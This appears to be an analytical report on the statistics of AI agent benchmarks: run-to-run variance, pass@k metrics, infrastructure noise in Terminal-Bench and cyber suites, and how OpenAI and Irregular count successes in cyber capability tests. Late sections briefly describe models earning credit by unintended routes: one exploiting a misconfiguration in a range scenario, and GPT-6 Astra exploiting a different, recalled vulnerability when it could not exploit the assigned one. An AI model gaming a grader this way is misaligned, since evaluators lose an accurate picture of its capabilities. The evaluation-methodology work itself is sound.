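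A change in an agent's wording can then change its actions. The KTH researchers describe two attempts by Qwen3-32B, both at temperature 0, at a task that required changing the Paginator class in the web framework Django. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then one attempt continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first agent searched a single file whose location it had guessed, while the second searched a whole directory, so from then on they were reading different outputs. The first put its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program, and the second solved the task.

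The example shows how attempts diverge, but not that the early divergence decided the result. The first agent had guessed the right file and only later made the mistake that caused it to fail. Attempts nearly always diverge within the first 1% of their length, yet many still end the same way. Devstral-2 on nano-agent, for instance, solved about half the tasks in every one of its five attempts. Bjarnason and colleagues expect results to vary more on longer tasks because differences have more time to build up. That is plausible, but they did not measure it, and a longer task also gives an agent more chances to notice and fix a mistake.

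### What deterministic inference would fix

Thinking Machines wrote replacement routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these routines, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the server ran slower. In a test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the new routines, and 42 after the company improved one of them.

An agent's run repeats exactly only if the model produces the same text and the commands return the same output each time. The tester also has to keep the same hardware and software versions, since either can change the rounding. Some customers of commercial services can no longer choose temperature 0. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists temperature among the settings that developers must leave out of their requests.

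Full determinism would eliminate run-to-run variance without making the score more accurate. Devstral-2 would get the same score on nano-agent every time, but that score could be 60.6% or 66.6%, and a trivial change to the prompt might move it from one to the other. Each task would always be solved or never be solved, so pass@5 and pass^5 would both equal the single-run score. The tester would learn nothing about the success probability p, which is what matters for an attacker whose attempts vary. Determinism is useful for checking that a change to the scaffold has no side effects, but to estimate p, a tester needs attempts that differ, for example by using a new random seed for each.

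### Why five attempts help less than the average suggests

At the recommended temperature, DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt. Its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would have been 88% (1 − 0.656⁵) and pass^5 would have been 0.5% (0.344⁵).

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@5 if all tasks were equally hard | pass^5 | pass^5 if all tasks were equally hard |
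|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 88% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 99% | 49.1% | 10% |

The tasks therefore differed greatly in difficulty for the same agent, but there are at least 37% that DeepSWE-preview sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Tasks it always solves count towards pass^5, so they make up at most 15.5% of the total. Tasks it never solves count as failures in pass@5, so they make up at most 47.1%.

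Four extra attempts added 18.5 points, compared with the 53 points expected from the average alone if all tasks were equally difficult. The largest gain in any of the 12 configurations was 24.9 points, for Devstral-2 on R2E-Gym at temperature 0. The paper's introduction describes 24.9 points as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance, but this can't be right, because pass@5 and pass^5 for DeepSWE-preview are 37.4 points apart.

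Differences in difficulty between tasks also make a run's overall score vary less. A task with success probability p contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the number solved, which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and zero for a task that the agent always or never solves. If all tasks had been equally difficult, the standard deviation of DeepSWE-preview's scores on R2E-Gym would have been 2.1 points instead of 1.5. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on 128 tasks, in which the agent never solved 83 tasks and always solved 10. The variance of its score was about a third of what it would have been with equally difficult tasks.

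### From 500 tasks to 40

If tasks succeed or fail independently of one another within a run, the standard deviation of the score is

√(v / N)

where N is the number of tasks and v is the average of p(1 − p) over them. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks means that v = 500 × 0.015² = 0.1125. A suite of 40 tasks with the same v has a standard deviation of √(0.1125/40) = 0.053, or 5.3 points. Multiplying 1.5 by √(500/40) gives the same answer.

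On 40 tasks, 5.3 points is about two tasks. Two runs by the same agent would differ by three or more tasks about 40% of the time.

The KTH results can be used to check whether tasks are independent within a run. For a single task, pass@5 minus pass^5 equals 5x(1 − x), where x = p(1 − p) and p is the chance of solving the task in one attempt. Since x can't exceed 0.25, the gap of 37.4 points for DeepSWE-preview puts the average x between 0.081 and 0.100. If tasks were independent, the standard deviation between run scores would then be 1.3 to 1.4 points, and the measured one was 1.5. For Devstral-2 on nano-agent, the calculated range is 1.1 to 1.2 points, and the measured value was 1.1. If some runs had gone badly as a whole, perhaps because of an overloaded server, the measured values should be clearly higher than the calculated ones.

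The other assumption, that a small suite has the same mix of tasks, is much less safe. v depends on the agent as well as the suite, and it is near zero for an agent that can do almost none of the tasks or almost all of them. Measuring v for cyber agents requires repeated runs on cyber tasks.

### Repeated runs on cyber tasks

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) points out that security benchmarks usually report a single run or an average. The repeated tests that do exist are far smaller than the KTH study. The closest in design is *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), whose tasks concern known flaws in the core of the Linux and Windows operating systems. It reports five extra runs of the complete suite with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The model solved between 8 and 13 of the 25 Linux tasks per run, averaging 40.8% with a standard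 deviation of 7.2 points, and between 3 and 6 of the 20 Windows tasks, averaging 24.0% with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. Scaling the KTH figure of 1.5 points to suites of these sizes gives standard deviations of 6.7 and 7.5 points, which is close for Linux and too high for Windows.

The results of the retries explain the difference. On Linux, GPT-5.4 solved 21 of the 25 tasks (84%) at least once in five runs, not far below the 93% expected if all tasks were equally difficult. On Windows, it solved only 7 of 20 (35%), compared with an expected 75%. It failed the other 13 on every attempt, so they added nothing to the variance.

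Jang and colleagues had already published one run for each system, with 12 Linux tasks and 7 Windows tasks solved. Both results are above the average of the repeats, and the Windows result is better than any of the five repeats. The Windows prompt changed between the published run and the repeats, so chance may not be the only reason for the Windows difference.

Two runs are enough for a rough estimate of v, because two attempts at a task disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), an agent had to reproduce 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. It succeeded on 56 in the first run and 52 in the second, with 11 cases succeeding only the first time and 7 only the second. The two runs therefore disagreed on 18 of the 100 cases, and half that rate gives v = 0.09. When the researchers reran the 37 cases that had failed twice, the third run added one success and further repetitions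 added none, although a few more failures cannot prove that the remaining 36 cases were impossible.

In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), the pass or fail result for a CTF task changed 18.9% of the time between test conditions, excluding cases of cheating. The paper concludes that two runs can differ by about four of its 23 tasks. About four results do change on average, but gains partly offset losses, so the totals typically differ by about two tasks, and about 95% of differences would be within four. The test conditions may have caused some of the changes. *MobileCybench* (2026) tested every combination of agent and task settings twice. Of the 77 combinations that succeeded at least once, 47 succeeded both times. The published rates imply 250 combinations, so the two runs disagreed for 12% of them.

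*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which several national AI safety institutes also ran Cybench repeatedly, giving two unnamed open-source models ten attempts at each of the 40 tasks. The models averaged roughly 8% and 10%, with standard deviations of about 2 to 3 points, well below 5.3. On 79 easier tasks from InterCode, they averaged 57% and 68%. One model had mixed results on 45 of those tasks and the other on 39. With one of the prompts, the standard deviation reached 5.5 points.

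The next table puts these results on a common scale. The last column shows the standard deviation each test would have on 40 tasks with the same v. For the three tests marked "calculated", it comes from the share of results that changed.

| Test | Tasks | Run-to-run standard deviation | Scaled to 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues, median (coding) | 500 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| Jang and colleagues, Linux | 25 | 7.2 | 5.7 |
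| Jang and colleagues, Windows | 20 | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| *Patch-to-PoC* | 100 | 3.0 (calculated) | 4.7 |
| *Every Model Cheats* | 23 | 6.4 (calculated) | 4.9 |
| *MobileCybench* | 50 per agent | 3.5 (calculated) | 3.9 |
| Joint exercise, Cybench | 40 | 2.0–3.1 | 2.0–3.1 |
| Joint exercise, InterCode | 79 | Up to 5.5 | Up to 7.7 |

Most of the cyber figures fall between 4 and 6 points, so the estimate from coding applies reasonably well to agents with middling scores. It is too high for agents that rarely succeed, like the two on Cybench, and for agents that nearly always succeed. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a test of how fast agents operate a computer, the model Astra attempted each of 50 tasks five times. It fully solved 42 tasks every time, two four times and six never. Its pass@1 was 87.2% and its pass@5 was 88.0%, so four more attempts at every task added less than a point.

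*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) describes run-to-run variance in its pilot tests as "generally low" and uses only three attempts at each of ten CTF challenges. But it gives partial credit for reaching checkpoints, so an agent that just misses the flag loses only part of the score for that challenge. In an all-or-nothing suite of ten tasks, the same miss would lower the agent's score by ten percentage points.

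Even many repeats of a test can mislead if the test infrastructure fails. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four models 100 times each against a single practice target. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite succeeded fully in 85 attempts, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and a small Qwen model in 25. Errors from Anthropic's overloaded servers cut short Claude's other 39 attempts, so its count is not evidence that the model often fails. In an earlier draft, Erdem counted those errors as refusals by the model.

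## How computing resources change scores: Anthropic's experiment

A memory limit can also lower a score, and its effect can be harder to see in the logs than the server errors in Erdem's test. Anthropic ran into such a limit while setting up Terminal-Bench 2.0, a suite of 89 tasks that an agent carries out from a command line, such as compiling a program or fitting a statistical model. Anthropic's scores did not match the public leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

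The cause, according to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026), was how its system enforced resource limits. Container software reserves a guaranteed allocation for each container and kills the container if it reaches a separate hard limit. Anthropic had set both to the memory and processing power that Terminal-Bench recommends for each task, so the software killed any container that briefly needed slightly more memory. The leaderboard's provider let containers exceed their allocation temporarily.

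Anthropic then ran the suite with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six resource settings, from strictly enforcing the recommended amounts (1x) to setting no cap.

| Setting | Infrastructure failures | Score compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x, strict | 5.8% | – |
| 3x | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Chance alone would produce a six-point difference less than 1% of the time. In a similar test on SWE-bench, with 227 problems and ten attempts at each, scores rose steadily with memory but were only 1.54 points higher at five times the baseline. Anthropic expected a smaller effect because SWE-bench tasks need fewer resources. If results on these problems vary as much as in the KTH study, the standard error of the 1.54-point gap is about one point, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. The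 steady rise makes a real effect more likely, but its size is uncertain.

### Why the score climbed only above three times the specification

Between 1x and 3x, infrastructure failures fell by 3.7 points, but the change in the score was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.40). Anthropic found that most of the attempts that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway, because the agent was exploring when it hit the limit and had never been close to a solution.

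Between 3x and no cap, infrastructure failures fell by only 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, so avoiding crashes can explain at most 1.6 points of the rise. Anthropic attributes the rest to approaches that work only with generous resources, such as installing large packages or running test suites that need a lot of memory. In one task, fitting a Bayesian network, some models start by installing the usual Python packages for data science. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. The resource limit therefore affects whether the benchmark rewards economical agents or those that can make use of more resources.

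The turning point at 3x is less certain than the overall rise. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it made at each setting, and its significance test for the score compares the two extreme settings, so it doesn't test the difference between 3x and no cap.

Time limits can have an even larger effect. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou et al., 2026) tested 19 agents on a repaired version of Terminal-Bench and found that more than half of the failed attempts had run out of time. With the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex scaffold than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own scaffold. Multiplying the limits by 32 closed most of that gap and reduced GPT-5.4 mini's gap from 30 points to 5, so the gaps were mostly due to speed rather than ability.

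### What repetition can and cannot reveal

Some infrastructure failures are random. A connection might drop during one attempt and hold during the next, so the task has mixed results and the tester can find the cause in the logs. Running more attempts makes the score steadier, but the average is still too low if the tester counts crashes as failures.

Averaging more runs reduces random variation, but it doesn't remove the effect of a fixed setting, which affects every run in the same way. On a 40-task suite with a run-to-run standard deviation of 5.3 points, the standard deviation of the average is 1.7 points over ten runs and 0.5 over a hundred. If a memory limit lowers the score by six points in every run, the average of a hundred runs is also six points lower. The tester then has a precise score for the agent under that limit, but can detect the limit's effect only by changing it.

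The Chinese AI company Z.ai found that the Claude Code scaffold crashed because Terminal-Bench's containers lacked a standard package it needed. According to Buchanan and colleagues, Z.ai's repairs to the environments alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. Other faults inflate scores. In one document-formatting task, the grader accepted wrong answers because a broken environment left it without the correct answer to compare against. After the repair, the success rate across all agents fell from 53% to 37%.

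Anthropic's staff noticed that scores changed with the time of day, probably because the model's servers respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, though they did not measure the effect. Ten runs in one evening may all be affected by the same slow servers. If the runs are spread over several days, server speed varies between them, and averaging their scores can even out its effect.

### Faults in cyber suites

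Cyber tasks depend on more infrastructure than most coding tasks, and the target server or the network can fail while the agent's own container runs normally.

*CTFusion* (2026) analysed 3,024 attempts at the university-level NYU CTF tasks. Problems in the execution environment ended 21% of failed attempts by the agent ENIGMA and 39% of those by the agent D-CIPHER. The difference suggests that the agents caused some of these problems, for example by starting a program that never finishes or one that waits for typed input. Testers should not automatically excuse such failures, because they are partly the agent's fault.

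In the joint exercise by national AI safety institutes, the testers searched the InterCode records for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and "Timeout", which appeared in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. These figures probably overstate how many failures were caused by infrastructure errors, since a slow command written by the agent can also time out, and *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* notes that the affected tasks were still solvable in other ways.

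A fault present in every run can make a task look hard, as Task 7 shows. Both models failed it in all ten attempts. The agent had to download a file, but its container could not look up the server's address, although the testers could open the file in an ordinary browser. The exact interval for ten failures therefore doesn't measure how often the agent would succeed with a working connection. On a suite of 79 tasks, a fault like this can lower an agent's score by up to 1.3 points in every run. Another task's prompt gave the wrong name for a file, and the testers attribute four failures in ten attempts to that error.

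A solution script can detect such faults if it runs in the agent's own container, with the same network and limits. Buchanan and colleagues also require spare capacity. When a task's resources are too tight, they increase the allocation to at least about 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grader need.

Reaching a limit does not prove that the limit caused the failure. On Cybench, one of the models in the joint exercise used up its 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts, yet doubling the budget produced almost no additional successes; the model had been repeating itself. The cyber studies count faults and exhausted budgets, but apart from this token test they don't vary the resources, so they can't show by how many points a memory or time limit lowers a score.

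### When six of forty tasks are missing

Infrastructure problems can also keep whole tasks out of a test. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* for GPT-5.2 (December 2025) reports results on CVE-Bench, a suite of 40 known weaknesses in real web applications. OpenAI ran only 34 of the tasks "due to some infrastructure porting challenges".

The score on the full suite has firm limits. If an agent's per-attempt score on the 34 tasks is s, then

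lowest full-suite score = 34s/40 = 0.85s

highest full-suite score = (34s + 6)/40 = 0.85s + 0.15

A score of 50% on 34 tasks could mean anything from 42.5% to 57.5% on all 40. The lower figure applies if the agent would fail all six missing tasks every time, and the higher figure if it would always solve them. VentureBeat reported a score of 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI released a week later. If that test also used 34 tasks, the full-suite score would be between 74% and 89%.

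The width of the range always equals the share of missing tasks, which is 15 points here. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at the 35 Cybench tasks it was given, out of 40, so its range is 87.5% to 100%. The range is much narrower for a large suite such as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran 477 of its 500 tasks for the o3 and o4-mini models, which leaves a range of 4.6 points. The ranges are calculated as if the measured score were exact, so run-to-run variance adds further uncertainty.

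Missing tasks can also affect comparisons between models. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 8 points higher on CVE-Bench than GPT-5.1 Thinking and 11 points lower than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. On 34 tasks, these gaps equal about 2.7 and 3.7 tasks. Either order would reverse if the lower-scoring model solved four more of the six missing tasks than the higher-scoring one. That is possible but would be surprising, so the missing tasks make the scores more uncertain than the ranking.

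The range covers every possible result on the missing tasks. A tester who believes these tasks resemble the others can report s alone, but tasks that are hard to install may differ because they involve unusual software or several connected services. Running even two or three of the missing tasks by hand would narrow the range.

### What to do with a crashed attempt

A tester can rerun a crashed attempt, leave it out or count it as a failure. If crashes happen at random, rerunning them or leaving them out gives the right score on average, while counting them as failures lowers the score in proportion to the crash rate. With a crash rate of 5.8%, a true success rate of 60% becomes 56.5%.

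The choice is harder when crashes depend on what the agent does. Suppose an agent uses a light method in half its attempts and succeeds in 80% of them. In the other half it uses a heavy method that would succeed 30% of the time, but the container runs out of memory in 60% of these attempts. With enough memory, the agent would score 55%. Counting crashes as failures gives 46%. Leaving crashes out gives 66%, because it removes most of the heavy attempts, which succeed less often. Rerunning crashed attempts until none crashes also gives 66%.

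*Handling Errors*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's manual for its testing software Inspect, warns of this bias in reruns. If only certain tasks trigger a bug in the agent, those tasks get extra chances. The manual advises testers to check afterwards whether rerun attempts have significantly different results from the rest. Leaving attempts out can also remove a task from the suite, if every attempt at it crashes, and the limits for missing tasks then apply.

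Counting crashes as failures affects pass^k the most. If an agent crashes in 5.8% of runs and succeeds in all the others, its pass^5 is only 74%, while its pass@5 is still almost 100%.

The right choice also depends on the purpose of the test. When Epoch AI compared companies that host the same models, it retried after service errors up to three times and then counted any remaining errors as failures, because it also wanted to measure reliability. For the model scores on its website, it reruns attempts until no errors remain, except in extreme cases. An attacker whose connection drops would normally start again, so rerunning is also better for estimating what an attacker could achieve.

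The tester should choose a rule before seeing any results and apply it to every model. The rule should state which events count as infrastructure failures, how many reruns are allowed and how to score an attempt that keeps crashing. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), a test of customer-support agents, treats a timeout of the test environment, an error in the grader or a provider outage of more than 90 seconds as an infrastructure failure and does not count it, but it does count a crash of the agent's own process. For cyber tests, a sensible rule would be to rerun failures that the agent could not have caused, such as a target that never started, and to score an attempt as failed if the agent exceeds a published memory limit.

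Testers also need a rule for slow servers, because waiting for them can use up an agent's time. Inspect lets testers set separate limits for working time and clock time, and UK AISI gives an example with 10 minutes of working time and 30 minutes of clock time. With some providers, however, Inspect counts retried requests as working time.

Testers should also publish the number of crashes and the score with and without them. Leaving out the interrupted attempts in Erdem's test raises Claude Sonnet 4's score from 61% to 100%. In Buchanan and colleagues' breakdown of Terminal-Bench results, the filter for infrastructure errors removed about 27% of all attempts. If half of the remaining attempts had succeeded, the success rate across all attempts could be anywhere from 36.5% to 63.5%, depending on how many of the removed attempts would have succeeded.

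### Anthropic's recommendations and their limits

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed allocation of computing resources and a higher hard limit for each task. The gap between them should be wide enough to prevent accidental crashes but narrow enough that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a hard limit of three times the allocation met these criteria. Testers should report the multiple they use and run the suite at different times and on different days. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points until the settings are documented and matched.

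The advice is based on tests of Anthropic's own models. The same trends seem to hold for other models, but the company has not tested this rigorously. Anthropic acknowledges that the multiple of three may not suit other benchmarks.

"Within noise" is also a weak standard when there are few runs. On a 40-task cyber suite with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, the mean scores from ten runs at each of two settings could differ by more than 4 points without the difference being statistically significant. A small test could therefore lead evaluators to accept a limit that changes the score considerably. The 3-point threshold is also too low for such a suite, because 3 points is little more than one task.

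Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the time, memory and processing power for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with ample resources and then chose settings that did not affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. The maintainers also treat any change to the agent's resources as a new major version, after which testers have to rerun all their attempts.

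## Counting rules in OpenAI's and Irregular's cyber tests

In its system card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI counted success differently in each of three cyber tests.

| Test | Attempts per task | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Professional-level CTF tasks | 16 | pass@12 |
| CVE-Bench, 34 of 40 tasks | Not stated | pass@1 |
| Cyber range, 9 scenarios | 16 | PASS for at least one success, otherwise FAIL |

The results help OpenAI decide whether a model has "High" cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on which models need extra safeguards. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. OpenAI studied past incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating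 consistently. OpenAI uses CVE-Bench to test consistency. A model must excel on all three tests to count as High, although that alone is not enough.

### Single attempts on CVE-Bench

In CVE-Bench, the agent has to find and exploit a weakness in a web application without seeing the source code. OpenAI's security experts consider these weaknesses relatively straightforward, so OpenAI uses pass@1 to measure how consistently a model finds them. OpenAI says consistency matters because a model that needs fewer attempts finds weaknesses more cheaply, and because defenders may have systems that look for repeated attempts. On average, an agent that succeeds on 10% of attempts fails nine times for every success, compared with once for every four successes at 80%, and each failure gives the defenders another chance to notice.

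Pass@1 only partly measures consistency because, unlike pass^k, it doesn't require an agent to succeed on every attempt. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports three attempts per task on CVE-Bench for that model, which is enough to calculate pass^3 as well.

Pass@1 also doesn't measure how noticeable a single attempt is. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) links the model's higher CVE-Bench score to running many commands and trying different tools "with an almost brute-force approach". Such an attempt could set off a defender's alarms many times and still count as a first-try success.

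### What "the best set of rollouts" could mean

OpenAI makes 16 attempts, or rollouts, at each CTF task and records "the pass@12 metric over the best set of rollouts". The standard pass@12 estimate averages over every possible group of 12 attempts, so a task with one success in 16 scores 75% and a task with two scores 95%.

But "the best set" could mean the best 12 of the 16 attempts. A single success in the 16 would then give the task a score of 100%, which makes the measure pass@16. This would raise the expected score by at most 10.5 points, which happens when the agent has about a 7% chance of solving each task on each attempt. For tasks that the agent usually solves, the two calculations give almost the same result.

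OpenAI may instead have run several sets of 16 attempts with different prompts or scaffolds and reported the best set. According to the card, OpenAI tried a variety of such methods, so this reading is plausible. Choosing the best setup makes sense for estimating what a model can do, but the highest of several noisy scores is too high on average. With three equally good setups and a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score would be about 2.5 points too high. The cards for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.4 use the same wording, so the ambiguity affects all three models.

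### How often a scenario gets a false FAIL

In the cyber range, an agent has to plan and carry out a chain of steps through a simulated network. OpenAI used to group the scenarios into "light" and "medium". Since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it has marked each scenario PASS or FAIL, which it says better measures individual capabilities.

If an agent has a probability p of completing a scenario in one attempt, it gets a FAIL with probability (1 − p)^16.

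| Success probability per attempt | Chance of a FAIL in 16 attempts | Attempts needed to reduce that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 299 |
| 5% | 44% | 59 |
| 10% | 18.5% | 29 |
| 20% | 2.8% | 14 |

After 16 failures in 16 attempts, the exact 95% interval for the per-attempt success rate p runs from zero to 21%. A FAIL is therefore compatible with a success rate that would be very useful to an attacker. At 20% per attempt, five attempts give a 67% chance of at least one success.

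A PASS is just as vague, because a model gets the same mark for one success in 16 attempts as for 16. One success is compatible with a success probability from 0.2% to 30%, while 16 successes mean it is probably at least 79%.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed a scenario called Financial Capital, and GPT-5.2, released a month later, failed it. This could easily be chance. If both models had a 10% chance of success per attempt, one would pass and the other fail 30% of the time, and at 5% per attempt this would happen 49% of the time. Knowing how many of Codex-Max's attempts succeeded would help to settle the question. Five or more successes would be significantly different from GPT-5.2's none in 16 by the usual 5% standard (Fisher's exact test), but four would not.

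A real difference is also plausible, because Codex-Max can keep working after it fills its context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once), and OpenAI let it use up to ten windows. OpenAI mentions this ability when it reports that Codex-Max beat GPT-5.2 on CVE-Bench.

A PASS can also be wrong. Codex-Max completed another scenario, Leaked Token, by using an unintended misconfiguration, and OpenAI first marked the result PARTIAL. After repairing the scenario, OpenAI listed both Codex-Max and GPT-5.2 as failing.

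### From PASS and FAIL to a capability threshold

GPT-5.2's FAIL on Financial Capital probably didn't affect its classification. Codex-Max passed that scenario, but OpenAI still rated it below High because its CVE-Bench results were not consistent enough. GPT-5.2 did worse than Codex-Max on CVE-Bench.

False FAILs matter more for a model near the threshold. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt on each of four scenarios will get a FAIL on at least one of them 56% of the time. If a company required a PASS on all nine scenarios, a model with the same chance on each would meet the requirement only 16% of the time, although an attacker who kept trying could expect to complete every one.

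OpenAI treated GPT-5.4 as High even though it failed four of 15 scenarios. The company was not certain that the model had High capability, but could not rule it out because the model met all of OpenAI's "canary thresholds". The threshold for the range therefore can't require a PASS on every scenario. This approach is sensible for a test that produces more false FAILs than false PASSes.

The GPT-5.4 card also combines the marks into a single pass rate for each model:

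| Model | Scenarios passed | Combined pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 7 | 47% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 | 53% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 12 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 11 | 73% |

OpenAI calls GPT-5.4 "a step down" from GPT-5.3-Codex, but the gap comes from one scenario, Firewall Evasion. GPT-5.2-Codex passed the repaired Leaked Token scenario, which both newer models failed. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance.

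The 47% for GPT-5.2 Thinking is 7 passes out of 15 scenarios, which counts as failures four scenarios where the table has only a dash for this model. Its pass rate on the other 11 is 64%. GPT-5.2-Codex failed all four, so GPT-5.2 Thinking might well have failed them too, but the table doesn't show whether it did.

Publishing "3/16" instead of "PASS" would take no more space, and it would let readers calculate a confidence interval for each scenario and judge whether two models differ by more than chance.

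### Intervals that cover only part of the uncertainty

OpenAI calculates 95% confidence intervals for pass@1 by bootstrapping. It resamples each task's recorded attempts at random with replacement, recalculates the score, and repeats this many times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting scores.

If an agent succeeds in all three attempts at a task, every bootstrap resample of those attempts also contains three successes, so the task adds nothing to the width of the interval. But an agent with a 90% chance of success per attempt will succeed in all three 73% of the time, and could still fail the next one. Across all tasks, a bootstrap from three attempts captures on average only two-thirds of the run-to-run variance, so the interval is about 18% too narrow, and with one attempt per task it would have zero width.

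OpenAI acknowledges that these intervals can be too narrow, especially when a task's pass rate is near 0% or 100% and there are few attempts. They also leave out task-sampling variance, which a later section adds. OpenAI describes no interval for pass@12 or for the range, and the corresponding passage in the GPT-5.4 card no longer mentions intervals.

### New counting rules for GPT-6 Astra

By September 2026, OpenAI's models had saturated the older tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) retires both the CTF tasks and CVE-Bench for this reason and replaces them with several new benchmarks, which have their own counting rules.

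One of these is ExploitBench, which has 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The grader checks for 16 steps of progress and combines the results of five attempts. If any attempt succeeds in running the agent's own code, the agent gets full credit for that vulnerability. Otherwise, the score is the number of steps reached in at least one attempt, divided by 16. If five attempts each reached three steps, with no overlap between attempts, the score would be 15/16, or 94%, although each attempt alone would score only 19%. This rule is even more lenient than pass@5, which gives no credit for partial progress.

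Astra scored 100%, so for every vulnerability, at least one of its five attempts ran code. An agent can get a perfect score even if many of its attempts fail. With a 50% chance of success per attempt on each vulnerability, it would do so 27% of the time, and with a 70% chance, 90% of the time.

OpenAI also suspects that Astra memorized some of the old vulnerabilities from its training data. In one task, the model couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different one and used that. ExploitBench gave the attempt full credit. ExploitGym, another benchmark in the card, would have counted it as a failure because its rules require the agent to use the intended vulnerability.

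OpenAI therefore built a second version with 20 vulnerabilities disclosed after Astra's training data ended. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 39.0% for Astra and 11.5% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If these are simple shares of successful attempts, OpenAI must have made at least ten attempts per vulnerability. Ten attempts per vulnerability would be 200 per model, with 78 successes for Astra and 23 for Sol.

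For SRE-Bench, in which agents work out what 262 compiled programs do without seeing their source code, OpenAI reports both pass@1 and pass@4:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@4 if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% | 96% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% | Almost 100% |

For pass@4, OpenAI presumably counted a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. Its description, "the maximum accuracy achieved by any of the trials", could also mean the best of four runs of the whole suite, but that is very unlikely. A run's score at Astra's level should have a standard deviation of at most 2 points, so the best of four runs would hardly ever be 11 points above the average.

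Retries let Astra solve nearly every task that it failed on a typical first attempt. Sol still failed 31% of the tasks four times in a row, mostly because it lacked the ability to solve them and not because of bad luck. However, the 262 tasks come from only 19 original programs, so they are much less varied than 262 unrelated tasks would be.

The card gives 95% intervals for its jailbreak tests, in which attackers try to talk the model into giving forbidden help, but the text of the cyber section gives none. In some of those jailbreak tests, the attacker gets up to n attempts and the defence succeeds only if it holds every time. The defender's score is therefore one minus the attacker's pass@n, which is the right measure when an attacker can keep trying.

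OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the level above High. Under the definition in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal. Part of the evidence for Astra's rating came from long tests supervised by experts. Astra took 29 hours to build a working exploit for a browser and another 12 to adapt it to the official release. It took up to 12 hours to build one for an operating system.

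These tests don't give a success rate. Each could use up to 64 subagents (helper copies that work on parts of the problem), so a single attempt may have included many tries. One success is enough to show that Astra can break into a given system, however many attempts it took. Two targets are weaker evidence that it can break into "many" systems, and OpenAI combined them with benchmark results and tests by an outside company.

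OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) separates the cyber tests that inform the Critical assessment from those that are only informational, which makes it easier to see which counting rules matter for that assessment.

### An average and a count of scenarios solved

The outside company was Irregular, which tests AI models for their developers. Its results don't always agree with OpenAI's. On OpenAI's range, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed four scenarios that GPT-5 had failed, but in Irregular's tests it solved 26 of 41 challenges and GPT-5 solved 29. OpenAI notes that Irregular did not have time to fully use Codex-Max's ability to work across several context windows. The three-challenge gap could also be due to chance.

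CyScenarioBench is a private suite in which agents carry out long attacks on simulated company networks. In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that Astra had an average success rate of 59% on the suite and succeeded at least once on 9 of the 10 scenarios.

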